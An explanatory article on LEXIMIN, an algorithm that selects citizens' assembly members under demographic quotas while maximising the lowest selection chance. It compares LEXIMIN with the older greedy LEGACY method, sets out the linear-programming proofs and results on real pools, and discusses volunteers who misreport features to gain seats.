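# LEXIMIN: a fair algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies

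## How citizens' assemblies are selected, and why equal chances conflict with quotas

LEXIMIN is an algorithm for choosing the members of a citizens' assembly from a pool of volunteers. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked partly by lot, who meet over several days or weekends to hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. LEXIMIN meets the demographic quotas that the organisers set and, within those quotas, makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Nature, 2021).

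Sortition, the practice of filling public roles by lot, goes back to ancient Athens. The Athenians drew jurors, a governing Council of 500 and panels that approved new laws by lot, although citizens first had to put their own names on the list, as Fishkin (2019) notes in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. In a modern revival of the practice, the Irish parliament convened a 99-member assembly on abortion in 2016. The assembly recommended legalisation, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018.

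### From 30,000 letters to 110 seats

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on reaching net zero emissions by 2050, and its selection process was typical. According to the assembly's report, Parliament sent letters to 30,000 addresses. It drew 80% of them at random from the national address file and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Anyone aged 16 or over at an address could volunteer, and volunteers answered a few questions about themselves and their views on climate change. The assembly counted 1,748 positive replies, but later research on this case uses a pool of 1,727.

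The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, then used a computer to choose 110 people from the pool, at most one per household. The selection had to meet quotas for age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence, and concern about climate change. A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given feature, and a panel is a set of pool members of the right size that satisfies every quota. The final list had 88 urban members (80%) and 22 rural members (20%), close to the national split of 82% to 18%.

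A selection algorithm picks one panel at random, and each volunteer's selection probability is their chance of being on it. With *n* people in the pool and *k* seats, these probabilities always average *k/n*. For Climate Assembly UK, the average was 110/1,727, or 6.4%.

The pool was not representative of the country. Procaccia, one of LEXIMIN's designers, reports in Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that 63% of the volunteers had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of Britons. A draw with equal chances for everyone in the pool would have given this group about 69 of the 110 seats, but it received 31.

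No algorithm that meets the quotas can then give everyone an equal chance. The selection probabilities of all the people who share a feature add up to the expected number of seats they fill. Their average probability must therefore lie between the lower and upper quotas for that feature, each divided by the number of such people in the pool. Around 1,090 highly educated volunteers competed for 31 seats, so their average chance was 2.8%, while the other 640 or so competed for 79 seats and had an average chance of 12%.

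Climate views were a more extreme case. About 5% of the population said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change, which would have meant nearly 90 people in a pool of this size, but only four volunteers gave that answer. Three of the 110 seats went to people with this view, so each of the four had roughly a three-in-four chance of being selected. Climate Assembly UK partly made up the shortfall by giving extra seats to people who were "not very concerned".

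### What equal chances and quotas are each for

If everyone who was invited accepted, a uniform draw of 110 people from the whole population would give everybody the same chance of selection. It would also tend to produce a panel that resembles the population, with about 55 women on average and between 45 and 65 about 95% of the time. Political theorists have mostly written about this idealised draw. They value it both for its equal chances and for its representativeness, but these two goals conflict when most people decline.

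One argument for equal chances is that each person is owed one. Engelstad, whose 1989 account of the benefits of sortition became a standard one, linked the strongest normative argument for sortition to social equality and individual welfare, and that argument depends on everyone having the same chance. Peter Stone treats public office as a good to be allocated. On his view, as Flanigan and colleagues summarise it, if all citizens have an equal claim to office and there are too few seats, an equal lottery is the only just way to allocate them. A volunteer with a negligible chance of selection therefore has a complaint on this view, however well balanced the final panel looks.

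Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, also base political equality on random sampling. They define political equality as equal consideration of everyone's preferences, and they reject both quota sampling and self-selection because only a random sample gives everyone an equal chance of taking part.

Descriptive representation means that a panel's make-up mirrors the population's. Fishkin values it because it lets us infer from a panel's conclusions what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. That inference requires a sample that is representative in both demographics and attitudes. An assembly of climate enthusiasts, for example, could deliberate very well and still reveal little about the country. Stone accepts descriptive representation only as a means to something else, according to the blog post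 *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (2013).

Practitioners tend to ask for both quotas and equal chances. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* calls for a microcosm of the public and for everyone to have an equal opportunity of selection. Achieving both is impossible with a skewed pool, so Flanigan and colleagues propose keeping the quotas fixed and making the chances as equal as the quotas allow. Organisers who care more about equality can loosen the quotas.

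### Why stratified sampling is not enough

Stratified sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing representative samples, divides the population into non-overlapping groups called strata, assigns each an exact number of seats, and draws at random within each. Lohr points out in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* that the Athenian jury lottery worked in roughly this way, with the ten tribes as strata. The method suited Athens because every citizen belonged to exactly one tribe.

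Modern quotas overlap, so a young woman from Wales counts towards the quotas for women, her age group and Wales. Turning these quotas into strata would require a separate stratum for every combination of features. Climate Assembly UK's categories had 3 genders, 4 age bands, 12 regions, 3 education levels, 5 answers on climate concern, 2 ethnic groups and 2 types of area, which multiply to 8,640 combinations for 110 seats. Nearly all of them would get no seat. Strata also need exact seat numbers, whereas organisers usually allow a small range between a lower and an upper quota. Climate Assembly UK described its draw as "random stratified sampling", but its computer had to satisfy overlapping quotas, which is a different and harder problem.

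### LEGACY and the conservative woman

The program that solved it was a greedy algorithm, one that takes whichever step looks best at the moment. Flanigan and colleagues call it LEGACY. It fills the panel one person at a time, and before each pick it calculates a "need" for every feature:

$$\text{need}_f = \frac{\text{lower quota for } f - \text{members already chosen with } f}{\text{people with } f \text{ still in the pool}}$$

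LEGACY finds the feature with the highest need and draws one person uniformly at random from the remaining pool members who have it. If this fills a feature's upper quota, the algorithm removes everyone else with that feature from the pool. It repeats these steps until the panel is full. If the pool runs out first or the finished panel breaks a quota, the algorithm starts again.

Other organisations used similar methods. The Belgian group G1000 measured need as a difference instead of a ratio. Nexus, in Germany, drew uniformly from the pool and removed people as their features reached the upper limits. All of these methods are designed to find a valid panel, and each person's chance of selection is a by-product of the procedure.

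The resulting chances of selection can be very unfair, even when the quotas allow everyone an equal chance. Flanigan and colleagues construct a pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. An organiser must choose 200 of them, including at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives.

Here it is easy to give everyone an equal chance. Drawing 100 of the 1,000 men and 100 of the 1,000 women uniformly at random gives each person a 10% chance. Every such panel meets the quotas because it has 99 or 100 liberals and 100 or 101 conservatives.

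LEGACY, by contrast, never selects the conservative woman. At the start, the need for liberals is 99/999, slightly higher than the 99/1,000 for women and for men and the 99/1,001 for conservatives. The algorithm therefore draws its first pick from the liberals, who are all women. That lowers the need for liberals and for women, so men now have the highest need, and the second pick is a conservative man. Liberals then have the highest need again. The alternation continues for 198 picks, and the conservative woman is never eligible because the algorithm never draws from "women" or from "conservatives".

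After 198 picks, all the lower quotas are met and the needs tie at zero. She can then be picked only if the tie-breaking rule selects one of her two features for the last two seats. She would be one of about 900 candidates each time, so her chance is at most 0.2%. If the rule selects other features, she has no chance. Flanigan and colleagues prove that in larger versions of this example, her chance can become an arbitrarily small fraction of the equal share.

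LEGACY can give some people a very low chance of selection in real pools as well as invented ones. In simulations on Climate Assembly UK's pool, the lowest selection probability under LEGACY was below 0.03%.

### Equal among volunteers, or equal among everyone?

So far, "equal chances" has meant equal chances among the people in the pool, which is the equality LEXIMIN is meant to promote. A year earlier, four of its five designers had pursued a more ambitious kind. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tried to give everyone in the population an equal chance of reaching the panel.

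Their idea is to favour volunteers who were unlikely to volunteer. Suppose *r* people out of a population of *N* receive invitations, and person *i* accepts with probability $q_i$. The method selects each pool member with probability

$$\pi_i = k \cdot \frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{pool}} 1/q_j}$$

Each invited person adds, on average, $q_j \times 1/q_j = 1$ to the sum in the denominator, so the sum is close to *r*. The chance of going from population to panel is then about

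$$\frac{r}{N} \times q_i \times \frac{k}{q_i\, r} = \frac{k}{N}$$

The participation probability cancels, and everyone has the same chance.

This target differs from LEXIMIN's, and the two can conflict. Suppose one volunteer comes from a group where 1% of invitees accept, and another from a group where 5% do. The 2020 method gives the first volunteer five times the second's chance of selection from the pool. Equality within the pool would give both the same chance, but people in the second group would then be five times as likely to end up on the panel.

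The guarantee holds only if every $q_i$ is known and nonzero, and if the organisers send enough letters that even the least willing kind of person would be plentiful in the pool relative to the number of seats. The mathematics also determines the quotas, which practitioners would want to set in advance. For Climate Assembly UK, the theorem guarantees only that a group entitled to 20 seats will get between 5 and 35. In the actual computation, every group came within 5 seats of its proportional share, which is still looser than organisers like.

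Nobody observes the participation probabilities, so they must be estimated with a statistical model. Flanigan and colleagues assumed that each feature independently gives a person some chance of declining, and fitted the model by comparing the pool with 1,915 European Social Survey respondents. They estimated an average participation probability of 2.9% and a minimum of 0.78%. They left climate concern out of the main analysis because the four unconcerned volunteers were too few to fill a proportional share of seats. In a simulated population of 60 million based on these estimates, their method gave everyone close to an equal chance of selection, while chances under the greedy algorithm ranged from less than half the equal chance to 1.3 times it.

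By 2021 the same researchers had decided against using this approach in practice. Flanigan and colleagues argue that equality across the population is well defined only if people decide at random whether to volunteer, as the model assumes. Someone's chance of selection could also vary widely with a machine-learning estimate of their willingness to volunteer, which raises concerns about bias and transparency. The quotas are also too loose. LEXIMIN takes the pool and the quotas as given and needs no such estimates.

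Differences in how readily people volunteer cannot make up for LEGACY's lowest selection probabilities. Across ten real pools, the average selection probability was typically more than 100 times the lowest one. To offset that gap, a person would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible because the average citizen already accepts 2 to 5% of the time.

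### The objection that volunteers select themselves

In a 2021 reply to the Nature paper titled *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a critic on the blog Equality by Lot thinks all of this misses the real problem. Quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool only if, within each quota group, willingness to volunteer is unrelated to the opinions people would hold after informed consideration. The critic finds that assumption absurd and calls quota adjustment "cosmetics".

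Suppose a group of people have identical recorded features, but only half of them trust public institutions. If the trusting half accepts invitations 6% of the time and the other half 2%, three-quarters of the group's volunteers will be trusting. The quotas will seat the right number of people from the group, but most of them will be people who trust public institutions.

LEXIMIN does not correct this imbalance, and its designers do not claim that it does, since it starts from the pool as it is. The 2020 method goes further by correcting for combinations of features, whereas quotas handle each feature separately. But it estimates willingness only from recorded features, so in the example it would estimate everyone's willingness at 4% and leave the imbalance unchanged.

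Quotas do more than make a panel look representative. They cut the share of highly educated members from 63% in the pool to 28% on the panel, which matters to the extent that education is related to opinion. A quota on climate concern acts on a relevant attitude directly. Bias remains in traits that organisers didn't ask about, and its size is hard to know because they learn nothing about the people who never reply. Fishkin's Deliberative Polls interview a random sample before inviting it, so researchers can compare those who come with those who stay away. Fishkin and Luskin found few differences, most of them modest. This is encouraging evidence of what good incentives can do, but it comes from a different recruitment method.

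The blog proposes dropping quotas, drawing a simple random sample and leaving empty seats for those who decline, as "absent members". At Climate Assembly UK's estimated acceptance rate of 2.9%, about three of 110 seats would have been filled. The critic would see that as a reason for organisers to pay participants properly and give assemblies real power, so that more people accept.

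## What LEXIMIN computes and what is proved about it

LEXIMIN uses the pool and the quotas to compute a panel distribution, which is a list of panels with a probability for each. It then draws one panel at random according to these probabilities, so the fairness of the selection depends entirely on the distribution.

### The model and the leximin order

Number the pool members from 1 to *n*, and let $x_i$ be 1 if person *i* is on the panel and 0 if not. For each feature *f*, let $N_f$ be the pool members who have it, $\ell_f$ its lower quota and $u_f$ its upper quota. A panel is any choice of the $x_i$ that satisfies

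$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = k, \qquad \ell_f \le \sum_{i \in N_f} x_i \le u_f \ \text{ for every feature } f, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

These conditions form an integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good commercial and free solvers. Organisers can add other linear rules. For example, the code documented in the Sortition Foundation's *Committee Selection Algorithms* (2026) includes a rule for each household that its members' $x_i$ must add up to at most 1.

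If a panel distribution picks panel *P* with probability $\lambda_P$, then person *i*'s selection probability is the total probability of the panels that include them:

$$p_i = \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P$$

Leximin compares two panel distributions by sorting each one's selection probabilities from lowest to highest and finding the first position where the two lists differ. The distribution with the higher probability at that position is better. For example, if three people are competing for one seat, chances of 20%, 30% and 50% are better than chances of 20%, 20% and 60%, because the lowest values tie and the second-lowest is 30% rather than 20%. Under maximin, which compares only the lowest values, the two distributions tie.

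### Selection as fair division

Fair division, a field of economics and computer science, studies how to share things among people with competing claims. Flanigan and colleagues treat panel selection as a fair division problem in which each panel is a public good and society can choose only one, possibly by lottery. A pool member values a panel at 1 if they are on it and at 0 otherwise, so their expected utility is their selection probability. Procaccia (2025), in the lecture slides *Sortition*, describes a panel distribution as a way of dividing a total selection probability of *k* among the pool members.

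That total never changes, because every panel has *k* members. A utilitarian, who prefers whichever option has the largest sum of utilities, would so be indifferent among all panel distributions, including one that always picks the same panel. Pareto efficiency, the requirement that nobody can gain without someone else losing, doesn't distinguish between them either, since every panel distribution satisfies it. Envy-freeness, by contrast, would require equal chances for everyone, which most quotas rule out.

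What remains is to measure how evenly the probability is spread. Flanigan and colleagues built a general framework that can optimise several measures from the fair division literature:

- Nash welfare is the product of all the selection probabilities, $\prod_i p_i$. Higher is fairer.
- The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income inequality, is $\sum_i \sum_j |p_i - p_j| \,/\, (2nk)$. Lower is fairer.
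- The Atkinson index is $1 - \frac{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$ for a chosen $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Lower is fairer, and a larger $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to people with small chances.

The framework also covers maximin. Leximin needs extra work because no single number can express its ordering, so LEXIMIN runs the framework several times.

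One can reasonably object to the absolute priority leximin gives to whoever is worst off. For four people competing for one seat, leximin ranks selection chances of 11%, 11%, 11% and 67% above chances of 10%, 10%, 40% and 40%, while Nash welfare and the Gini coefficient both rank the second set higher. Flanigan and colleagues chose leximin because LEGACY's most glaring fault was how low its lowest selection chances were. If people with certain combinations of features had almost no chance of selection in one assembly after another, the process would in effect exclude them and their perspectives.

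The choice of measure matters less when the quotas are mild. The lowest selection probability cannot exceed the average, *k/n*, so if the quotas allow everyone to have exactly *k/n*, leximin gives everyone that probability. Nash welfare does too, since the product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. LEXIMIN gives the conservative woman in the example, whom LEGACY almost never selects, the same 10% chance as everyone else.

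### Five volunteers and three seats

Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a pool of five people. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. A panel must have two young people and one old person, including at least one woman and at least one man. Five panels are possible, because the only other combination of two young people and one old person is Alice, Ciara and Ella, which includes no man.

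| Panel | LEGACY | LEXIMIN, as published | All leximin solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 | *t* |
| Ciara, Bob, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 − *t* |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 − *t* |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 + *t* |

Under LEGACY, with one rule for breaking ties, Ella is on two panels that are each chosen with probability 1/6, so her chance of being selected is 1/3. Alice's and Ciara's chances are 7/12 each, Bob's is 2/3, and Dan's is 5/6.

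The leximin solution follows from the quotas. Bob and Ella compete for the one old seat, so their chances add up to 1 and the lower of the two is at most 1/2. Alice, Ciara and Dan compete for the other two seats, so the lowest of their chances is at most 2/3. LEXIMIN reaches both limits by giving Bob and Ella a 1/2 chance each and the other three a 2/3 chance each, which raises the lowest selection probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

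Many panel distributions give these same chances. In the last column of the table, *t* can be any number from 0 to 1/6, and it cancels out of every person's total. Alice, for example, gets 1/3 + *t* + (1/3 − *t*) = 2/3. The published solution has *t* = 1/12.

### Building the list one panel at a time

With five panels, one can solve for the best probabilities directly, using one variable per panel. A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN uses column generation, which starts with a few panels and adds another only if it could improve the result.

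In the first round the aim is maximin. Over the panels found so far, the algorithm solves the linear program

$$\text{maximise } x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P \ge x \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_P \lambda_P = 1, \qquad \lambda_P \ge 0$$

A solver for linear programs also returns a dual value for each constraint, and these values give each pool member $i$ a weight $y_i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Only people with the lowest selection probability can have a positive weight. The weights are chosen to make the largest total weight of any panel on the current list as small as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this total, *z*, equals the best *x*.

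The algorithm then uses an integer programming solver to find, among all panels that meet the quotas, the one whose members have the highest total weight. If that total exceeds *z*, the algorithm adds the panel to its list and solves the linear program again. Otherwise, the round ends.

Here is how the first round can go for the five volunteers, starting from a single panel. When several sets of prices are equally good, we assume the solver spreads them evenly.

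| Panel just added | Lowest probability | Prices | Most expensive panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 0 | Dan 1/2, Ella 1/2 | Alice, Dan, Ella: 1 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/2 | Bob, Ciara, Dan, Ella 1/4 each | Ciara, Bob, Dan: 3/4 |
| Ciara, Bob, Dan | 1/2 | Bob 1/4, Ciara 1/4, Ella 1/2 | Ciara, Dan, Ella: 3/4 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/2 | Bob 1/2, Ella 1/2 | every panel: 1/2 |

The lowest probability reaches 1/2 with two panels, but the algorithm has to add two more to prove that 1/2 is the maximum. At the end, Bob and Ella each have a dual weight of 1/2 and everyone else has 0. Every panel includes exactly one of them, so every panel has a total weight of 1/2 and no new panel can raise the lowest probability.

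A short argument shows why the algorithm can safely stop there. Take any panel distribution at all, including one that uses panels the algorithm has never seen. Because the prices add up to 1, they define a weighted average of the selection probabilities, and an average is never below the lowest value:

$$\min_i p_i \;\le\; \sum_i y_i\, p_i \;=\; \sum_P \lambda_P \sum_{i \in P} y_i \;\le\; z$$

The last step holds because no panel has a total weight above *z*, so no distribution can do better than *z*, and the current one already achieves it. The round must also end. Every panel on the list has a total weight of at most *z*, so any panel added for exceeding *z* is new, and the number of panels is finite.

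In practice, the algorithm starts from several panels. The Sortition Foundation code uses a solver to find a panel with the highest total weight, multiplies the weights of its members by 0.8, and repeats, so that later panels tend to contain different people. Then, for each person not yet on any panel, it looks for one that includes them.

The method has a precedent in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018), which used leximin to allocate spare classrooms in a Californian school district to charter schools. It also used dual linear programs and an integer program that searched for violated constraints. Flanigan and colleagues extended column generation to nonlinear objectives. For example, Nash welfare gives each person a weight of $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is their chance of selection, so someone with half the chance of another person gets twice the weight.

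Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, that the idea extends to any problem where a lottery over outcomes makes sense and utilities are not negative. In such problems, a solver that can maximise a weighted sum of utilities is enough to find a leximin lottery. If the solver is approximate, the lottery is approximately leximin by the same factor. Weighted sums can therefore be used to find a leximin panel distribution, even though a plain sum of utilities cannot rank panel distributions.

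### Which probabilities to fix

LEXIMIN's first round finds the highest possible minimum probability. To raise the second-lowest probability, and then the third, the algorithm must identify the people whose probabilities cannot exceed that minimum.

The algorithm should not fix the probability of everyone who happens to be at the minimum in one optimal solution. For example, a coin flip between {Alice, Bob, Ciara} and {Alice, Dan, Ella} is optimal for the first round and gives Bob, Ciara, Dan and Ella a probability of 1/2 each. Fixing all four at 1/2 would keep Ciara and Dan from getting the 2/3 that they can have.

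The weights in the inequality above separate the two cases. An optimal panel distribution has a minimum of exactly *z*, so the weighted average must also equal *z*. A weighted average can equal the lowest value only if everyone with a positive weight has that value. Anyone with a positive weight therefore has a probability of exactly *z* in every optimal distribution, and LEXIMIN can fix their probabilities at *z*. In the example, these people are Bob and Ella.

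The next round keeps the fixed probabilities unchanged and maximises the lowest probability among everyone else. With Bob and Ella at 1/2, the four panels already on the list can give Alice, Ciara and Dan 2/3 each. The dual variables for these three are now 1/3 each. Every panel contains exactly two of these three young people, so again no new panel helps. LEXIMIN fixes all three probabilities and finishes after two rounds.

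The dual variables for the people whose probabilities are not yet fixed add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and each round fixes at least one more person's probability. LEXIMIN therefore ends after at most *n* rounds. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the result is leximin-optimal by showing that, after every round, each fixed probability equals that person's probability in the leximin solution. Their implementation solves the linear programs with an interior-point method, which tends to make more dual variables positive at once and so reduces the number of rounds.

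### Panels are hard to find, but a few are enough

No known method is guaranteed to find even one panel quickly. Flanigan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a panel exists is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method would also make it possible to solve a large family of other problems quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof translates a known hard problem, exact cover by 3-sets, into panel selection. Given 3*q* objects and a collection of triples of them, the problem is to decide whether some *q* of the triples together contain every object exactly once. In the translation, each triple becomes a volunteer, and each object becomes a feature that a volunteer has if their triple contains it. The panel must have *q* members, with exactly one member having each feature. Such a panel exists if and only if an exact cover does.

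Even when a panel that meets the quotas is guaranteed to exist, no selection algorithm, fair or unfair, can always find one in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP. LEXIMIN leaves this search to the integer programming solver, which performs well on the kind of quotas organisers set. If the quotas contradict each other, LEXIMIN detects this on its first call to the solver, whereas LEGACY would restart forever.

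A second result explains why column generation can work with a short list of panels. Represent each panel as a point with *n* coordinates, one per pool member, with a 1 for those on the panel and a 0 for the rest. The selection probabilities under a panel distribution are a weighted average of these points. Carathéodory's theorem says that any weighted average of points in *n* dimensions is also a weighted average of at most *n* + 1 of them. So some optimal panel distribution uses at most *n* + 1 panels, which is 1,728 for Climate Assembly UK. The bound drops to *n* because the coordinates of every panel add up to *k*, so the points lie in a space with one dimension fewer.

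### Guarantees for individuals

Flanigan and colleagues prove two guarantees for pool members under LEXIMIN. One is that people with exactly the same features have the same selection probability. If two such people had different chances, swapping them in every panel would give another valid panel distribution, since both count the same toward every quota. Using a coin flip to choose between the original and swapped distributions would give both people the average of their two chances and leave everyone else's unchanged. That would raise the lower of the two chances, so the original distribution was not leximin-optimal. The proof works only if every swapped panel is valid, which may not hold under a household rule because one of the two people may live with another volunteer.

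LEXIMIN also guarantees a selection probability of at least 1/*n* to anyone who could be on some panel. One way to achieve this bound is to choose a panel that includes each such person, one panel per person, then draw one of these people uniformly at random and use their panel. LEXIMIN maximizes the lowest probability among them, so it must do at least as well. The bound is weak when there are many seats. At Climate Assembly UK it is 0.06%, about a hundredth of the average probability, though LEGACY's lowest probability there was even lower.

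No selection algorithm can guarantee two other properties that sound just as reasonable. Population monotonicity requires that nobody already in the pool gets a higher chance of selection when more people join. A counterexample is a panel of three that must include at least one person with each of four features, A, B, C and D. Four volunteers have a different single feature each, a fifth has A and B, and a sixth has C and D. Only two volunteers have more than one feature, so at least one of the single-feature volunteers must have a positive chance. If it is the person with only A, then without the sixth volunteer that person would have no chance, because the only valid panel would be the fifth volunteer and the people with only C and only D. The sixth volunteer's arrival therefore raises that person's chance. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the other three.

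Committee monotonicity requires that nobody's chance of selection fall when the panel grows. Suppose one volunteer has feature A, another has B, a third has both, and the quotas require exactly one person with each feature. A panel of one must consist of the third volunteer and a panel of two must consist of the other two, so the third volunteer's chance falls from 1 to 0. This example is somewhat artificial because the quotas stay the same as the panel doubles, whereas an organiser would normally raise them.

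### The same chances from different panels

The leximin order uniquely determines each person's selection probability. Kurokawa and colleagues prove, for a general class of problems, that each person's utility is the same in every leximin-optimal solution. To see why, suppose two optimal solutions give some people different probabilities, and let *v* be the lowest probability that the two solutions do not assign to exactly the same people. Choosing between the solutions by a coin flip averages each person's two probabilities, which raises everyone who had *v* in only one solution above *v*. Fewer people remain at *v* and nobody falls to it, so the mixture is better than either solution, a contradiction.

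The panel distribution is not unique, as the free choice of *t* showed. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that implementation details therefore determine which distribution an assembly gets. In the run above, the algorithm never added {Alice, Bob, Dan} to its list, so it ended with *t* = 0. If it had favoured Alice in the ties where it favoured Ciara, and vice versa, it would have ended with *t* = 1/6.

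This affects who serves with whom. Alice and Ciara have identical features and the same 2/3 chance of selection, but with *t* = 0, Alice sits with Bob in 1/3 of draws and Ciara sits with him in 1/2. De Azevedo and Gölz define a stricter property, higher-order equal treatment of equals, which requires that swapping two people with identical features leave the panel distribution unchanged. Among the leximin solutions for the five volunteers, only *t* = 1/12 satisfies it. Column generation does not guarantee the property, even in the simple case of non-overlapping groups with exact seat numbers. In that case, LEXIMIN gives each person the same chance as stratified sampling would, but it can draw only from the few panels on its list, while stratified sampling can produce any valid panel.

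## Tests on real pools: fairness, manipulation and variety of panels

The value of LEXIMIN's guarantee depends on how unfair LEGACY was in practice. Flanigan and colleagues ran both algorithms on ten pools that six organisations in Europe and North America had supplied from past assemblies. The panels had between 20 and 170 seats, with quotas in four to eight categories such as age or region.

LEXIMIN's selection probabilities are exact, but the researchers had to estimate LEGACY's by running it 10,000 times on each pool. The person LEGACY picked least often in those runs may just have been unlucky, so the researchers estimated that person's chance of selection from a second batch of 10,000 runs. The table gives the upper end of this estimate, at 99% confidence, for four of the pools.

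| Pool | Volunteers | Seats | Average probability | Lowest, LEGACY | Lowest, LEXIMIN | LEXIMIN running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sf(e), Climate Assembly UK | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
| obf | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |
| nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| mass | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |

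The formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% when someone appears on none of the 10,000 panels, so the true chance could be much lower. LEGACY did reasonably well on the outlier, a pool called "mass" whose quotas rule out relatively few panels.

Across the ten pools, the lowest selection probability under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average, with a median of 49%. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all the probabilities, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower under LEXIMIN than under LEGACY in nine pools (median 12) and hardly changed in "mass". The largest drop, from 59% to 43% in "obf", is roughly the difference in income inequality between Namibia and the United States.

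Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, since most of the pool data are private and researchers must ask for access. The data are restricted because they could identify participants. The ten pools are also not a random sample of assemblies. A larger comparison by de Azevedo and Gölz, one of whom co-designed LEXIMIN, also found LEXIMIN fairer than LEGACY, but by a smaller margin. On 47 pools that every algorithm in their study could handle, the average Gini coefficient was 50.5% under LEGACY and 44.1% under LEXIMIN.

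### Who lost out under LEGACY

The people LEGACY was least likely to select had many features that were overrepresented in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues measured this by dividing each feature's share of the pool by its share of the seats, taken as the midpoint of its quotas, and multiplying the results for all of a person's features. At Climate Assembly UK, the highly educated made up 63% of the pool and 28% of the panel, a ratio of 2.2. Two more features, each overrepresented by a factor of 1.5, would bring the product to about 5. In all ten pools, people with the highest products had some of the lowest chances of being selected.

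LEGACY would probably still give the same people a low probability of selection if the organisers sent a new batch of letters. With thousands of invitations, the share of volunteers with each feature changes little from one mailing to the next.

On the Climate Assembly UK pool, LEGACY represented broad groups such as young women about as accurately overall as LEXIMIN did. Flanigan and colleagues compared the expected panel share of every combination of two features with its share of the population, taken from a survey. The mean squared error was 0.00140 for LEGACY and 0.00136 for LEXIMIN, or a typical error of just under 4 percentage points for both. Some groups were off by more than 15 points, and both algorithms tended to misrepresent the same ones.

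The quotas explain most of this pattern. If half the seats go to older people and 30% to people without qualifications, both algorithms tend to give about 15% to older people without qualifications, even if the two features often occur together in the population. LEXIMIN makes selection fairer to individuals, but it barely changes how well such groups are represented. Organisers who care about a particular combination can give it its own quota, or add a penalty for misrepresentation to the fairness measure.

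### Lying about a rare feature

LEXIMIN raises the lowest probabilities without regard to the highest. In the 47-pool comparison, the highest selection probability averaged 97.5% under LEXIMIN, compared with 87.6% under LEGACY. If people with rare features are almost certain of a seat, other volunteers have a reason to claim those features falsely. Nobody can check some of their answers, such as how concerned they are about climate change.

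*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of manipulation. A climate assembly has eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. If she is selected, she also takes a seat meant for someone less concerned.

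Any algorithm that fills these quotas and treats members of a group alike creates this incentive to lie, but algorithms differ in how much a liar can gain. Flanigan and colleagues prove that under leximin, however large the pool, one person can in some cases go from no chance of selection to a guaranteed seat by lying. A coalition of any size below half the panel can also take one seat from another group for each coalition member.

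In an example of their construction, a panel of 20 needs ten young and ten old members, and also ten urban and ten rural members. The pool has 100 young urban, 100 old rural and 800 old urban volunteers, but no young rural ones. Every old urban member would need a young rural member to balance the quotas, so the 800 old urban volunteers have no chance of being selected.

One of them now claims to be young and rural. A valid panel can then consist of the liar, one honest old urban volunteer, nine young urban people and nine old rural people. Only panels of this kind give the other 799 old urban volunteers any chance of a seat, so leximin always picks one. Each of the 799 has a 1/799 (0.13%) chance, and the liar always gets a seat. The lie raises the lowest probability, which leximin maximizes first.

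This case is extreme because 800 people start with no chance of being selected. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, studied nine real pools and found nobody excluded. But experiments on eight real pools suggest manipulation does not depend on such exclusion. Flanigan and colleagues simulated larger pools by copying each one several times, then measured how much a single volunteer could gain by lying. Under leximin, the possible gain stayed high as the pools grew, even if the volunteer changed only one answer. Claiming the most underrepresented value of every feature also worked well, which requires only a rough idea of who tends to volunteer.

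Liars who copied the profile with the highest chance of selection gained less in larger pools, because the group with that profile grew too. Liars tended to gain the most by claiming a profile that no real volunteer had.

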